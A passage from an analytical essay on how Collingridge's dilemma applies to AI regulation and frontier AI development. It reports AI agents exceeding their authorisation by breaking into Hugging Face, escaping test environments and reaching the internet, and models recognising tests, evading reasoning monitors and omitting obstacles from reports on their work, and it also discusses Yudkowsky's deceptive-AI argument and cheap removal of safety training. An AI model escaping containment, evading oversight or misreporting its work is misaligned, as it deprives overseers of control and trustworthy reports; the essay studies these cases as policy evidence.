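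Rost's argument assumes that little is lost if preparations prove unnecessary, which seems right for his main example. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee to examine how government policy affects animals that can feel. A similar committee for AI would cost little, and a government could abolish it if it proved pointless. But the assumption doesn't hold for every precaution Rost discusses. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on creating artificial conscious experience. If that moratorium were a mistake, it could hold back research for decades.

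The dilemma also fits AI consciousness badly in one respect. Collingridge expected a technology's harms to become obvious eventually, as smog did. Rost cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that rival theories of consciousness will lead to contradictory conclusions about the same AI system, so there may never be proof. That makes waiting for proof pointless, but it also weakens Collingridge's remedy, because people cannot quickly correct a mistake they cannot detect.

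Some writers use the dilemma to argue for much stricter early controls. In *The Moral Check*, for example, Zaid Amin and two colleagues argue that every advanced model should have to pass fixed safety tests before release, whatever the commercial benefits. This works only if somebody knows beforehand which tests matter, and early in a technology's life people tend not to know.

Shen, a law professor in Shanghai, argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that governments make the dilemma worse through export controls, investment screening and subsidies, which restrict what people can develop early on and later make it harder for countries to learn from one another's regulations. Shen recommends stronger international law, cross-border networks of technical experts and more active rule-making by individual states. The last recommendation is in tension with Shen's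 view that competition between states to write the rules is a large part of the problem.

### Holding back

Adam Thierer gave almost the opposite reading in 2018 on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose stated purpose is to keep politicians' hands off the internet. He argued that the dilemma comes with "an implicit solution", which is to control new technologies while they are young. He connected this with the precautionary principle, which he described as the belief that society should restrict innovations until their developers can prove them harmless. Thierer thought that few scholars would admit to this belief and that they wrote about "anticipatory" or "upstream" governance instead. He also complained that they rarely explained what they would do.

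Thierer's complaint is unfair to Collingridge. The difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early on is an argument against precautionary bans, and Collingridge's own remedy was flexibility. The complaint fits some of the people who now cite the dilemma much better, including Amin and his colleagues, who come close to asking developers to prove that their models are safe.

Thierer concluded that society would adapt and "muddle through". The phrase comes from Lindblom, whose work Collingridge also drew on, so Thierer and Collingridge agree more than Thierer seems to have noticed. But Thierer expects people to keep adapting more or less as they always have, whereas Collingridge thought they could adapt only if they had kept their technologies flexible.

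Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) presents the question as a choice between two legal defaults, the precautionary principle and the "proactionary principle", which lets people innovate unless somebody shows a good reason to stop them. The choice matters most when little is known, because if nobody can prove that an AI system is safe or that it is harmful, whoever has the burden of proof will lose. The dilemma is a reason to expect little proof early on, but not a reason to put the burden on either side.

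Two years later, in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer asked Congress to block new AI regulators, licensing schemes and conflicting state laws for a limited time. Existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would still apply to AI. Thierer (2025) repeated the proposal to a House working group in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, arguing that it would give developers, especially small ones, room to try new things and give officials time to find out which problems needed rules.

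This policy reflects the prediction horn of the dilemma, although neither document mentions Collingridge. Both leave out the control horn, and Thierer does not consider how much harder it might be to change AI once the learning period is over.

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, the House approved a version of the idea in May 2025, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A five-year compromise failed in the Senate, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* traces the "learning period" to Thierer but recommends a much narrower version. An American Enterprise Institute article reports that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, backed the moratorium even though he had signed his state's AI Act into law. He wanted to suspend state laws for several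 years to give Congress time to write a national one.

In September 2025, Thierer, testifying at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, contrasted a European habit of regulating first with an American habit of trying first. He asked for either another moratorium or preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. LawAI reports that Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that November. President Trump then issued an executive order. According to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, it directed the commerce secretary to identify state AI laws that conflicted with national priorities and withhold some broadband funding from those states. By then the argument was at least as much about who should make the rules as about when to make them, and the dilemma has little bearing on who should.

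A moratorium would also probably teach policymakers little, because state laws are one of the few ways to find out how AI rules work in practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered blanket preemption probably unnecessary for now, and suggested that policymakers experiment and revisit the division between federal and state powers over time. Thierer counters that a rule in California or New York effectively binds companies everywhere, so other states have to take part in the experiment even if they don't want to. This is a good objection to state rules on how companies train their largest models, but not to rules on how a state's schools or police use AI, most of which Thierer would leave to the states.

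His precedents are awkward too. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 began as a temporary measure, but Congress made it permanent in 2016. He also cites a 2004 law that, for eight years, was meant to stop federal regulators from setting most safety rules for passengers on commercial spacecraft. Congress has extended that ban several times, and it now runs until 2028. A learning period can become entrenched as well, because the companies that benefit from it will try to keep it.

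Dickinson and Frazier's *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) gives the fullest defence of the assumption that bad laws are especially hard to undo. They think legislators are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Once a statute passes, businesses reorganise around it and a compliance industry grows up with an interest in keeping it, so the law becomes entrenched in the way Collingridge described for technology. They point to laws that single out AI models by the computing power used in training. Legislators meant to catch only the very largest models, but many more will cross the threshold as computing power grows.

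Their best historical example is a fire-safety rule for furniture that California adopted in 1975 and did not replace until 2013. It led manufacturers across the country to use flame-retardant chemicals, whose health risks people understood only later. But the chemicals were themselves a technology that became entrenched with the law's help, so the case does not show that laws are harder to undo than technologies. American drivers were still buying leaded petrol some seventy years after it first went on sale, though no law had ever required them to.

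Dickinson and Frazier would mostly leave AI to the common law, in which judges apply general principles, such as reasonable care, to new cases. For example, a court can decide whether a company was at fault for publishing a chatbot's false accusation without a new law on chatbots. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have foreseen. But courts usually act after someone is harmed, so this approach works better for defamation than for a pathogen designed with the help of AI. Dickinson and Frazier accept that such large and novel risks may need their own temporary laws.

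### Keeping rules adjustable

For those cases, Dickinson and Frazier suggest three kinds of clause. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays a law until a condition is met, such as the regulator having enough experts to enforce it. A retrospective review clause requires someone to check later whether the law worked. All three are close to Collingridge's advice, but Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will use them much, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. Another article in Lawfare praises SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models, for requiring regular reviews of its definitions, but calls the law an outlier.

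*Enabling Principles for AI Governance*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more optimistic. CSET wants regulators to start with today's problems, even if they have to revise their first rules regularly, because the practice will prepare them for more advanced systems. This is a good argument for starting early, but it depends on the kind of rules they start with. Paulo Carvão and his colleagues warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that very prescriptive rules can lock early assumptions into law.

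If-then commitments are meant to avoid this by tying a rule to a condition instead of a date. Holden Karnofsky helped to popularise the term in 2024, when several AI companies had already adopted policies of this kind. Each commitment specifies a capability, a way to test for it and the safeguards that must follow. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must protect it from theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it. Nobody has to predict when a model will have this ability, or whether one ever will. People may agree to the safeguards more readily while the burden still seems distant.

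The people writing an if-then rule have to think of the capability first, though. In 1930, such a rule for refrigerants would have allowed CFCs because nobody had foreseen the harm they would do. Test results may also be ambiguous, in which case people argue about whether the condition has been met. And a company that makes its commitment voluntarily can rewrite it just as the safeguards are about to become expensive.

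Regulatory sandboxes deal with ignorance differently, by letting companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision before they sell it. Financial regulators used them first. The AI Act as passed in 2024 required every EU country to have one by August 2026, and Spain was the first to open one for AI. Eguiluz and his colleagues explain that companies get advice on how to comply and pay no fines for breaches as long as they follow the agreed plan, while the authorities can stop a trial that becomes dangerous. A sandbox can reveal problems that a product causes on a small scale, but it will probably miss those that appear only when millions of people use it.

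### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a good test of whether adjustable rules work, because it can be revised in several ways. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, about nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They made the Act revisable because they knew that new technology might surprise them again.

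| Part of the Act | How it can change |
|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses | The Commission can add or remove uses within eight listed areas, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| Computing threshold for the most powerful models | The Commission can change it in the same way |
| Banned practices | The Commission reviews the list every year, but changing it takes a new law |
| The whole Act | The Commission reports on it by August 2029 and every four years after that |

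The Commission can update details quickly but needs the legislators to make fundamental changes. The Centre for Future Generations predicted in 2025 that the Act would be hard to amend.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and ensuring human oversight. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. It originally proposed what was partly a sunrise clause, under which the duties would start when the Commission confirmed that the standards were available or at a final deadline, whichever came first. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).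 It moved the start for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The EU was somewhat flexible here. It took about eight months to change a law that had taken more than three years to pass, so the Centre's prediction was too gloomy. The same amendment banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, in response to harm that people had already seen.

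But the Act's review powers played little part in the delay, which required ordinary legislation. The change was also easy to make because the duties had not started, so few companies had finished adapting to them and nobody yet relied on their protection. Laws, like technologies, seem to be easier to change early on, so the delay is weak evidence of how easily the EU could rewrite these duties after ten years of use.

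The delay was not a correction in Collingridge's sense either, because the high-risk duties had no consequences to learn from yet, apart from the cost of preparing for them. Postponing the duties also delays evidence about whether they work.

The delay shows that the law was still flexible, but it makes AI somewhat more likely to become entrenched. Employers and banks have another sixteen months to build AI into their routines before the main duties apply. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their makers significantly change the design, so a later start should leave more systems outside the rules.

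### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report presented a version of this problem to governments in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the report, and about a hundred experts contributed. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared. The 2026 edition kept the term and added that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, the same worry Dickinson and Frazier have about statutes. Neither edition appears to cite Collingridge.

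The two dilemmas have the same structure, but acting late is a problem for different reasons. For Collingridge, a technology is hard to control late because so much has come to depend on it. Bengio and his colleagues were more concerned that AI capabilities might improve suddenly, so that a serious risk arrived before anyone had prepared for it. This could happen with a system that hardly anybody depended on. Even if its owner could switch it off within minutes, that would not help if someone had already used it to make a weapon. Flexibility is the natural remedy for Collingridge's problem, but policymakers facing sudden advances need early warning.

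The evidence dilemma also gives more reason for hope about what can be learned. Collingridge was writing about decisions under ignorance, but the report already lists many risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. The difficulty is mostly that the evidence on them is weak or slow to arrive. More testing can help with that, but not with risks that nobody has identified.

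The 2025 edition describes two ways companies and governments were trying to ease the problem. One is to decide in advance which safeguards new evidence of a risk should trigger, which is the idea behind if-then commitments. The other is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, which puts the burden of proof on them. Thierer has argued against that default for years.

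## Does advanced AI fit the dilemma?

The evidence dilemma assumes that people already know roughly which AI risks to look for, and for several of the worst ones they do. Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that they should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might act too quickly and irrevocably for its operators to intervene, so they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose was the one they really wanted. By contrast, CFCs had been on sale for about forty years before anybody suggested that they might damage the ozone layer.

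### What developers can foresee

Developers can also test for some dangerous abilities before they release a model. OpenAI sets capability levels in advance and ties safeguards to them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began a limited release two days later, with stronger safeguards.

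Forecasts of AI's technical progress have sometimes been good too. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of AI in 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, which he has conceded. They add that most observers did not expect "AI psychosis", the delusions that some people have developed during long conversations with flattering chatbots. They also note that many observers expected AI to manipulate elections, but little of that has happened apart from isolated cases like the Slovakian recording.

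Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to January 2023 in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. They warned that many of their claims about AI's limits would probably be out of date within a year or two. One such claim was that most systems completely lacked long time horizons and hierarchical plans. By 2026 companies were selling agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

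Those agents then surprised their developers. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a mistake in OpenAI's settings for DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

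Researchers had discussed AI systems escaping from their test environments for years, so OpenAI was not deciding under ignorance in Collingridge's strict sense here. The outcome was a known possibility, but OpenAI did not know how likely it was or how it would happen. This is an easier problem than the one Collingridge described, because people can often defend against an outcome without knowing what will cause it, as a ship's watertight compartments limit flooding however the hull is breached.

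We are still ignorant, in the strict sense, of how people will react to AI, as with chatbots and delusions. Collingridge would have recognised this as the same difficulty people in 1908 faced with the car.

AI also adds a difficulty that Collingridge did not consider: unlike a refrigerant, a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to the documentation, the new model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

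Tests based on past failures are also limited because a good result may not hold for a later model or a different kind of failure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an older model without its usual safeguards went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet within a month OpenAI had held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within its authorisation reliably enough. The earlier result may have been genuine, but it covered only one kind of failure in one model.

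Collingridge expected knowledge of a technology to improve with age. Knowledge of AI probably has improved inside the companies that develop it, but outsiders now know less in some respects. Leech and his colleagues complain that AI development has "gone dark" and that developers have replaced fairly complete papers with technical notes that leave out even a model's size. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose all the tests behind GPT-6.2's performance figures and designed some of them itself. This is one of the administrative arrangements that Collingridge thought protected mistakes from criticism.

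### Frontier AI on the four indicators of scale

Collingridge's indicators of scale give mixed results for frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time). The results also depend on whether we apply the indicators to a model or to the data centres that train and run it.

AI data centres can be built quickly. In 2024 the AI company xAI built one with 100,000 specialised chips in Memphis in 122 days, according to Nvidia, which made the chips. Construction of a much larger campus for OpenAI began in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and OpenAI was using the first part by September 2025. By comparison, Britain approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear station in 2016 and does not expect electricity from it until about 2030. But new power lines and power stations for data centres can take years, so the power supply may delay a project more than the buildings do.

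New models arrive even faster. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than twelve weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Frequent releases should make a faulty model easy to replace, but only if the fault is found quickly. Suppose a way of training chatbots makes some users dependent on them, and this takes two years to become obvious. A company that releases a model every three months will have released eight more by then, and all of them may have the same fault. A country that orders ten reactors before the first one runs has much the same problem, although fixing a fault in them would cost far more.

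The second indicator is unit size. The planned Abilene campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. But a data centre consists of thousands of similar machines, and its owner can switch off some and keep the rest running, which is impossible with a reactor's parts. In one sense the model is a larger unit than the data centre, because millions of people use the same model and a fault in it reaches all of them at once.

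Frontier AI's high capital intensity counts against it. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres with a total capacity of 10 gigawatts. Training costs have risen too. Leech and his colleagues reported that a single training run sometimes cost more than $10 million in computing alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of GPT-4, released in 2023, at more than $100 million. Once a company has paid for training and hardware, though, answering each query costs very little. Leech and his colleagues worry that these economics could leave a few rich organisations in control of AI. The same economics give a company, like the owner of a finished power station, an incentive to keep running what it has already paid for.

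The owner of an unwanted reactor can do nothing else with it, but a company that scraps a model can run another one on the same chips. So the control cost of one bad model is mostly the money spent on training it and the sales lost until it is replaced. The control cost of having built too much AI altogether would include the data centres, and would be enormous.

Specialised infrastructure may matter most over the long run. Leech and his colleagues describe the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that an idea in computing can succeed because it happens to suit the available hardware. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, made little progress for decades partly because ordinary processors could not train large ones. Then researchers found that graphics chips, developed for video games, did the necessary arithmetic very well. Hooker calls this winning the "hardware lottery".

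Manufacturers now design chips specifically for neural networks. If researchers discovered a safer kind of AI that ran badly on these chips, it would have to compete with neural networks that already had hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware built for them. Leaded petrol was similarly entrenched because refiners and engine makers had adapted to each other. No one knows whether a safer kind of AI is possible, so this form of entrenchment is easy to overlook.

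### What a company can take back

How hard it is to withdraw a model depends on who has its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

| Where the weights are | Who can stop the model | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| With the developer, before release | The developer | Anything the model did outside its test environment |
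| With the developer, which hosts the model for customers | The developer | Effects on users, and what rivals have copied from its answers |
| Published or stolen | Nobody | Every copy |

A hosted model is technically easier to recall than most physical products, such as cars. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement, OpenAI now has a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

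Users can make an AI model harder to withdraw. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Many users complained, including some who had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o had been available for only fifteen months. This was a small case, and OpenAI could have refused, but it suggests that people can become attached to a chatbot far faster than towns adapted to the car.

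However, developers cannot recall published weights. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to a model called LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Developers also cannot rely on a published model's safety training. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could remove most of it from one of Meta's later models for less than $200.

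Collingridge might still have seen benefits in publishing a model's weights. Independent researchers can examine them, so errors may come to light sooner, and users do not depend on one supplier that can change the product or raise its price. Publication therefore makes a model easier to monitor but makes its errors practically impossible to correct. This may be a good trade for a weak model, but it is a bad one for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

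### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the best evidence so far of how easily a company can stop training AI models. In August it paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. After the incident on 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's explanation of what it did during the pause.

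It mainly set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research environments. The agents found misconfigured services and flaws in open-source software that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now released one, so the exercise also protected many people with no connection to OpenAI.

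OpenAI deliberately looked for its own errors, found some, repaired them and cut its training environments off from the live internet. This is very close to what Collingridge meant by monitoring. OpenAI also reported that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their actions from its monitors.

Outsiders cannot yet confirm much of this. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

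The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a second piece of evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model fell short on safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In two tests, the new models were more likely than before to omit obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting on their work. OpenAI added instructions to its programming tool that reduce the problem, and says it is still investigating.

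GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. The blogger thezvi thinks this means OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models are harder to control and better at recognising tests, so the same score is less reassuring each time. I would conclude only that equal scores are weak evidence of equal safety.

Neither decision caused much disruption by Collingridge's standards. Nobody outside OpenAI relied on a model it had not released, and the company was selling a better one before the end of November. The decisions show that a developer can stop early, which Collingridge never doubted. The control horn concerns technologies that people have come to depend on. A fair test of it would be for OpenAI to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses had been using for a year.

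The eleven-day pause also hardly tested the effect of competition. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. A company can probably tolerate a pause that short, but it might be less willing to stop for a year, particularly if its rivals carried on. OpenAI accepts that the stronger evidence of safety it now requires during training will slow its releases.

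### When the first serious error may be the last

Collingridge's remedy depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that this will be possible with sufficiently powerful AI. He set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), and the central argument goes roughly like this:

1. A weak AI system with the wrong goals does limited harm, and its developers can correct it.
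2. A sufficiently powerful system with the wrong goals could kill everyone, so nobody would be left to correct it.
3. Developers cannot safely find out how a system behaves at the dangerous level by running it there, so they have to train and test it at safer levels.
4. Methods that work at safer levels may fail at the dangerous one, because some problems, such as a system that deceives its operators effectively, appear only when it is capable enough.
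5. So developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", using methods that they have never tested under the conditions that matter.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He suggests that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He agrees with Collingridge and Popper that people normally learn by trial and error, which is how the textbook would have been written, but he thinks we don't get to make the errors. He also thinks waiting would help only to a limited extent, because the necessary chips and ideas are widely available and other developers would reach the same level within a few years.

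The argument depends heavily on the fourth step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first dangerous system has a 1 per cent chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster. If people learn enough from smaller errors to halve the risk with each new system, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent, however many they build, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. But if they learn nothing from smaller errors about preventing such a disaster, the risk stays at 1 per cent per system, and the chance of disaster after a hundred systems is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

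The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. They were warnings from systems too weak to do irreparable harm, and OpenAI used them to improve its defences, so developers can learn something from small errors. But a model's ability to recognise a test or evade a monitor is an early form of the problem that Yudkowsky expects to make such lessons unreliable.

The scientists who restarted recombinant DNA research also faced a possible disaster they could not have corrected afterwards, and they relied partly on weakened bacteria to contain it. Developers can similarly contain AI with isolated test environments and limited permissions. The comparison is imperfect because AI agents can search for flaws in their containment, as OpenAI's did when the company asked them to, and bacteria do not.

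### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

The best-known case against this view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity, will have large effects but will change society only as fast as people and institutions can adapt. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

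Narayanan's slides for a talk with the same title divide the process into four stages, with an example of each:

1. Researchers develop a new capability, such as a large language model.
2. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor.
3. Early adopters start using the products, for instance to write simple apps of their own.
4. People and organisations adapt, perhaps until everyone has software made specially for them.

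Different factors limit the speed of each stage. The last can be especially slow because it may need new laws or ways of organising work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

They conclude that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to intervene between its development and its effects. In response to Yudkowsky, they argue that nobody would give a system control over something important until it had worked reliably on less important things, so serious flaws would show up first. They also think that people can control an AI system without perfecting its goals, by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and being able to shut it down. Their 2025 guide says this does not seem "particularly hard".

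They recommend resilience, the ability to respond quickly to harms that nobody predicted, instead of relying on what they call the false comfort of prediction. Collingridge's advice is almost the same. If they are right about diffusion, his remedy suits AI well.

They are probably right about many of AI's effects. Schools, hospitals and courts change slowly, and somebody can notice a harmful use of AI in one hospital before it spreads to the rest. The argument is weaker where a system can do harm before anyone has adopted it. The model that reached the internet in September had no customers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so slow public adoption gave nobody extra time in either case.

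Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent tools and a path to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that OpenAI's repairs are the sort of control they recommend. Both points are fair. But if that counts as deployment, the company that builds the system has no long delay between development and deployment. OpenAI's staff can let a model use company messages, code and infrastructure well before its release, and the company acknowledges that this increases the risk. The repairs also suggest that control is harder than the guide implies, since OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it could not rely on isolated environments alone.

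Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the disagreement depends on whether AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, arguing that a smarter system would still face the same obstacles in the outside world. They also said in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to building self-improving systems. That claim looks weaker now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first model it has publicly released at that level. However, OpenAI compares the effect to giving each of its researchers a very capable assistant engineer, which is far short of a system that improves itself without help.

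They also say a new technical breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because they never claimed that capabilities would stop improving. This is consistent, but it means most AI news cannot test their theory. It could be tested by how fast AI changes work and institutions, and by whether a serious harm ever arrives before adoption. They propose to help by turning their system for measuring AI agents into an early warning system. *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, suggests their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the essay's popularity has no bearing on whether its claims are true.

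### Can a technology misuse itself?

Leech and his colleagues claim that AI is unusual among technologies because it can misuse itself. With most technologies, misuse requires a person. A government that wants to prevent shootings, for example, can try to restrict guns or punish the people who fire them. Neither Collingridge nor his critics had much reason to consider technologies that could misuse themselves.

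"Misuse" may be the wrong word, since it usually implies that someone has a purpose, and it is unclear whether AI systems have purposes in the ordinary sense. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could be said to have malfunctioned, but unlike a car's failing brakes, they took a series of steps towards a result and found another route when one was blocked. Whatever the term, rules for users will not prevent harm that no user intended, so the developer has to build controls into the system and its surroundings.

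This complicates AI's place in Parson's typology. His *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts AI among the loosely defined technologies, the last of his three harder kinds. He suggests this kind may be an extreme form of another, in which the harm depends on how people react. The effects of a technology that can become almost anything depend even more on what people do with it than a smartphone's effects do. This is a very good description of chatbots, faked recordings and software that ranks job applicants.

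The dilemma describes the training of frontier models less well. Only a few companies train them, and the risk depends partly on what a system does unasked. This looks more like nuclear power and aviation as Parson describes them, where engineers make up for limited knowledge with several layers of protection. OpenAI's November statement uses the phrase "defense in depth", which nuclear engineers have used for decades.

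But AI lacks two of the advantages that Parson found in those industries. Few people object in principle to strict safety rules for reactors, whereas people disagree bitterly about whether to have them for AI. He also notes that operators understand a complex system better as they gain experience with a stable design, and that a major innovation sets them back. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades and learn from minor failures, whereas OpenAI's customers had GPT-6 Astra for less than three months before its successor arrived.

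## What was lost when AI writers took up the idea?

Most writers on AI cite only Collingridge's dilemma. Few use his indicators of scale or his advice on monitoring, though both are useful for thinking about frontier AI. Many of these writers learned of the dilemma from researchers on responsible innovation, who had already dropped much of the rest of his theory.

### What responsible innovation left out

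In their 2018 article, Genus and Stirling argue that researchers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge but seldom engage with his arguments. They name ten works from 2012 to 2014 that invoke the dilemma, but only three works that go on to discuss corrigibility, two of which are among the ten.

They reached this conclusion by reading Collingridge's books closely and comparing them with the newer literature. They did not count citations or draw a systematic sample, so the size of the gap is their judgement. They also wanted responsible innovation to become more democratic, which gave them a reason to stress the parts of Collingridge that support this. But they name the works, so a sceptical reader can check their reading.

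According to Genus and Stirling, this literature recognises entrenchment but tends to ignore the other obstacles Collingridge described, which are competition, dogmatism and large scale. Some of it also neglects Lindblom's influence on him, and many authors are unclear about the weakness of assigning probabilities to things nobody understands. They also think it contains little about accountability. Collingridge wanted people to judge a technology partly by qualities it already has, such as openness and reversibility, rather than only by its predicted results. A city considering police drones, for example, cannot know whether they will do more good than harm in ten years, but it can find out now whether outsiders may inspect the software and how much it would cost to end the contract.

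Some of Collingridge's ideas survived under other names. Genus and Stirling regard "responsiveness", the last part of the responsible innovation framework, as largely his corrigibility. Someone who learns the framework therefore learns part of his remedy without knowing it is his.

They also describe a political setting that may explain some of the neglect. In their view, European Union policy treated innovation of any kind as good. Officials started from the technologies that established firms were already developing, then looked for social problems those technologies might solve. Responsible innovation could easily become a way to introduce a chosen technology more carefully, with little discussion of whether to choose a different one. A dilemma about timing suits that purpose much better than a theory about who gets to choose.

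### Eight works on AI

The table classifies eight works on AI governance and ethics, published between 2021 and 2026, by the passages in which they discuss Collingridge, to check whether the same thing happened again. All eight name the dilemma. Six have already appeared in this report. The other two are *Ethical Assurance* (2021), on designing data-driven systems responsibly, and *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021), on the conflicting pressures on developers. The works are too few to show how common the pattern is, and they are not a random sample.

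| Work | What it takes from Collingridge | Where its own remedy comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethical Assurance* | Dilemma only | Humility about risks, and time to go back a step |
| *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* | Dilemma only, by way of Stahl | Developers' professional responsibility |
| Clarke and Whittlestone | Dilemma only | None; they propose questions for research |
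| *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* | Dilemma, with an outline of causes and remedies | The EU AI Act |
| *The Sentience Readiness Index* | Dilemma only | Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation |
| *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* | Dilemma only | A tool for comparing policies |
| *The Moral Check* | Dilemma only | Fixed release tests and scored forecasts |
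| *Architecture Without an Architect?* | Dilemma only, to help decide when to act | Maas's wider framework |

Seven of the eight papers take only the dilemma from Collingridge. Four describe a technology as "entrenched", but none explains how entrenchment builds up, and none mentions the hedging circle, large scale or the dogmatism of experts when discussing him.

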